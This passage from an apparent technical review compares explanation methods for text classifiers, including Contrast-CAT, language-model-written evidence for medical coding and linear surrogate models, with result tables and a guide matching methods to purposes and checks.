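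ExpNet processed 13.9 texts per second, close to the 19.2 for ordinary attention and far above the 0.2 for Integrated Gradients. However, Mihaila measured only agreement with people, arguing that this is a more principled standard than deletion tests, which produce unnatural text. Deletion does have this problem, but AT2, which learns from the measured effects of removing text, is still a better starting point for faithful explanations. ExpNet's 24 inputs also do not depend on the class, so it would highlight the same words for "positive" as for "negative".

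### Contrast-CAT

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, start from a different problem, which is that a token's vector contains much that has nothing to do with the label. They subtract the vectors of another text that the classifier considers very unlikely to have the label. For token i and class c, the score is

Σ over layers of: attention to token i × [∂f_c/∂Aᵢ · (Aᵢ − Rᵢ)]

Aᵢ is the token's vector in that layer, and Rᵢ is the vector at the same position in the reference text. Subtracting Rᵢ is similar to using a baseline in Integrated Gradients, except that the baseline is a real text and the method computes only one gradient.

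Contrast-CAT repeats the calculation with 30 stored references per class, each with a probability below 0.001 for that class. For each resulting set of scores, it deletes the top tokens from the text in order of score and records how far the probability falls. It then averages only the sets whose drop is at least one standard deviation above the mean drop.

Han and colleagues tested the method on BERT with four collections of reviews. The scores below summarise how far the probability fell as they removed the top 10 to 90 per cent of tokens, and higher is better. AttCAT, an earlier method, combines attention, gradients and token vectors without subtracting a reference.

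| Method | Amazon reviews | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.424 | 0.335 |
| AttCAT | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Contrast-CAT, random references | 0.513 | 0.634 |
| Contrast-CAT, references from the same class | 0.144 | 0.124 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.738 |

The choice of references matters, since random references did no better than AttCAT on these collections. But the deletion test favours Contrast-CAT, which has already used deletion on the same text to discard scores that would do badly. A test that replaces words instead of deleting them would be more independent.

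Han and colleagues also checked whether each method ranked the words differently for different classes. Ordinary attention and rollout ranked them identically across classes, with a correlation of 1.00, while the correlation for Contrast-CAT was below 0.05. Class-specific rankings are an important advantage in a classifier without label-wise attention.

For medical coding, the method would require storing 267,660 notes (30 references for each of 8,922 codes), unless many codes shared the same references. The subtraction also pairs tokens by position, so it compares the fiftieth token of one note with the fiftieth token of an unrelated note. That may be acceptable for short reviews, but there is less reason to expect it to work for long records.

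### Evidence written by a language model

A language model can also quote or write the evidence for a label directly. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do this as part of medical coding. For each finding, the model writes a short passage of evidence from the note, then the code and its official description.

Few notes have marked evidence, so the researchers first built a set of 200,000 short passages paired with codes. They used a larger language model to extract passages from notes whose codes were already known, with the option to return no evidence. The model also wrote new passages for rare codes, and rewrote those that failed checks for natural wording and fit with the code. The researchers then trained the smaller model to predict codes, first from these passages alone and then from both the passages and 248 full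 notes with marked evidence.

F1 for the codes was 57.2 per cent on MDACE, compared with 54.8 for PLM-ICD, and 67.3 per cent on a collection of outpatient notes, compared with 21.0. Of the written evidence, 98.9 per cent appeared word for word in the note, and 74.5 per cent overlapped with what the coders had marked. A stricter measure, which requires the shared words to make up more than half of the two passages combined, gave 54.2 per cent.

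These results make written evidence attractive to reviewers, who can read a complete phrase and find it in the record. Writing the evidence before the code also means it can affect the prediction. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the full notes alone, including evidence raised F1 for the codes from 36.8 to 43.9 per cent. But this is an effect of training and doesn't show that a particular passage led to a particular code. The model still has the rest of the note as input when it writes the code, and its prediction may have been fixed before it wrote the evidence.

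A developer can test this by replacing the written passage with one for another condition and letting the model continue. If the code stays the same, the passage did not determine it. The developer can also delete the passage from the note and run the model again to test whether the code depends on it.

Neither test helps if one system assigns the code and a separate language model explains it. Suppose a classifier assigns I10 because of a stock phrase that one hospital uses, and the language model finds "HTN" elsewhere in the note. That evidence justifies the code, but it hides the classifier's reliance on the stock phrase. A separate model is still useful as a second opinion. If it can return "no evidence", that result gives the coder a reason to look more closely.

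### Matching the method to the purpose

Developers who look for spurious cues need to see patterns across many notes. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, trained a linear model for each of 8,922 codes to imitate the predictions of DR-CAML. Each word has one weight per code, which a developer can inspect for odd phrases. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.79 with those of DR-CAML, but they often assigned different codes, partly because the researchers had not adjusted the linear outputs to the decision threshold. The researchers therefore advise checking that both models agree on a prediction before using the linear model to explain DR-CAML.

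The table matches the methods to four common purposes and gives the check that each one requires.

| Purpose | Method | Required check |
|---|---|---|
| Quick inspection | Label-wise attention without punctuation and special tokens, or AttInGrad if gradients are available | Compare the highlight with that of an unrelated label, and show the label's probability |
| Finding spurious cues | Signed contributions or gradient times input, collected over many texts, or a linear copy of the classifier | Remove or replace the suspected cue in real texts, run the classifier again, and repeat with a retrained copy |
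| Evidence for a reviewer | AttInGrad, attention trained on marked evidence, or passages quoted by a language model | Confirm that the passage is in the record, and have experts judge highlights for wrong labels as well as correct ones |
| Audit of the decision | Deletion and replacement of words in the classifier as deployed, with AttInGrad or Integrated Gradients to suggest which words to test | Compare with random spans of the same length, and include texts in which the decisive word is known |
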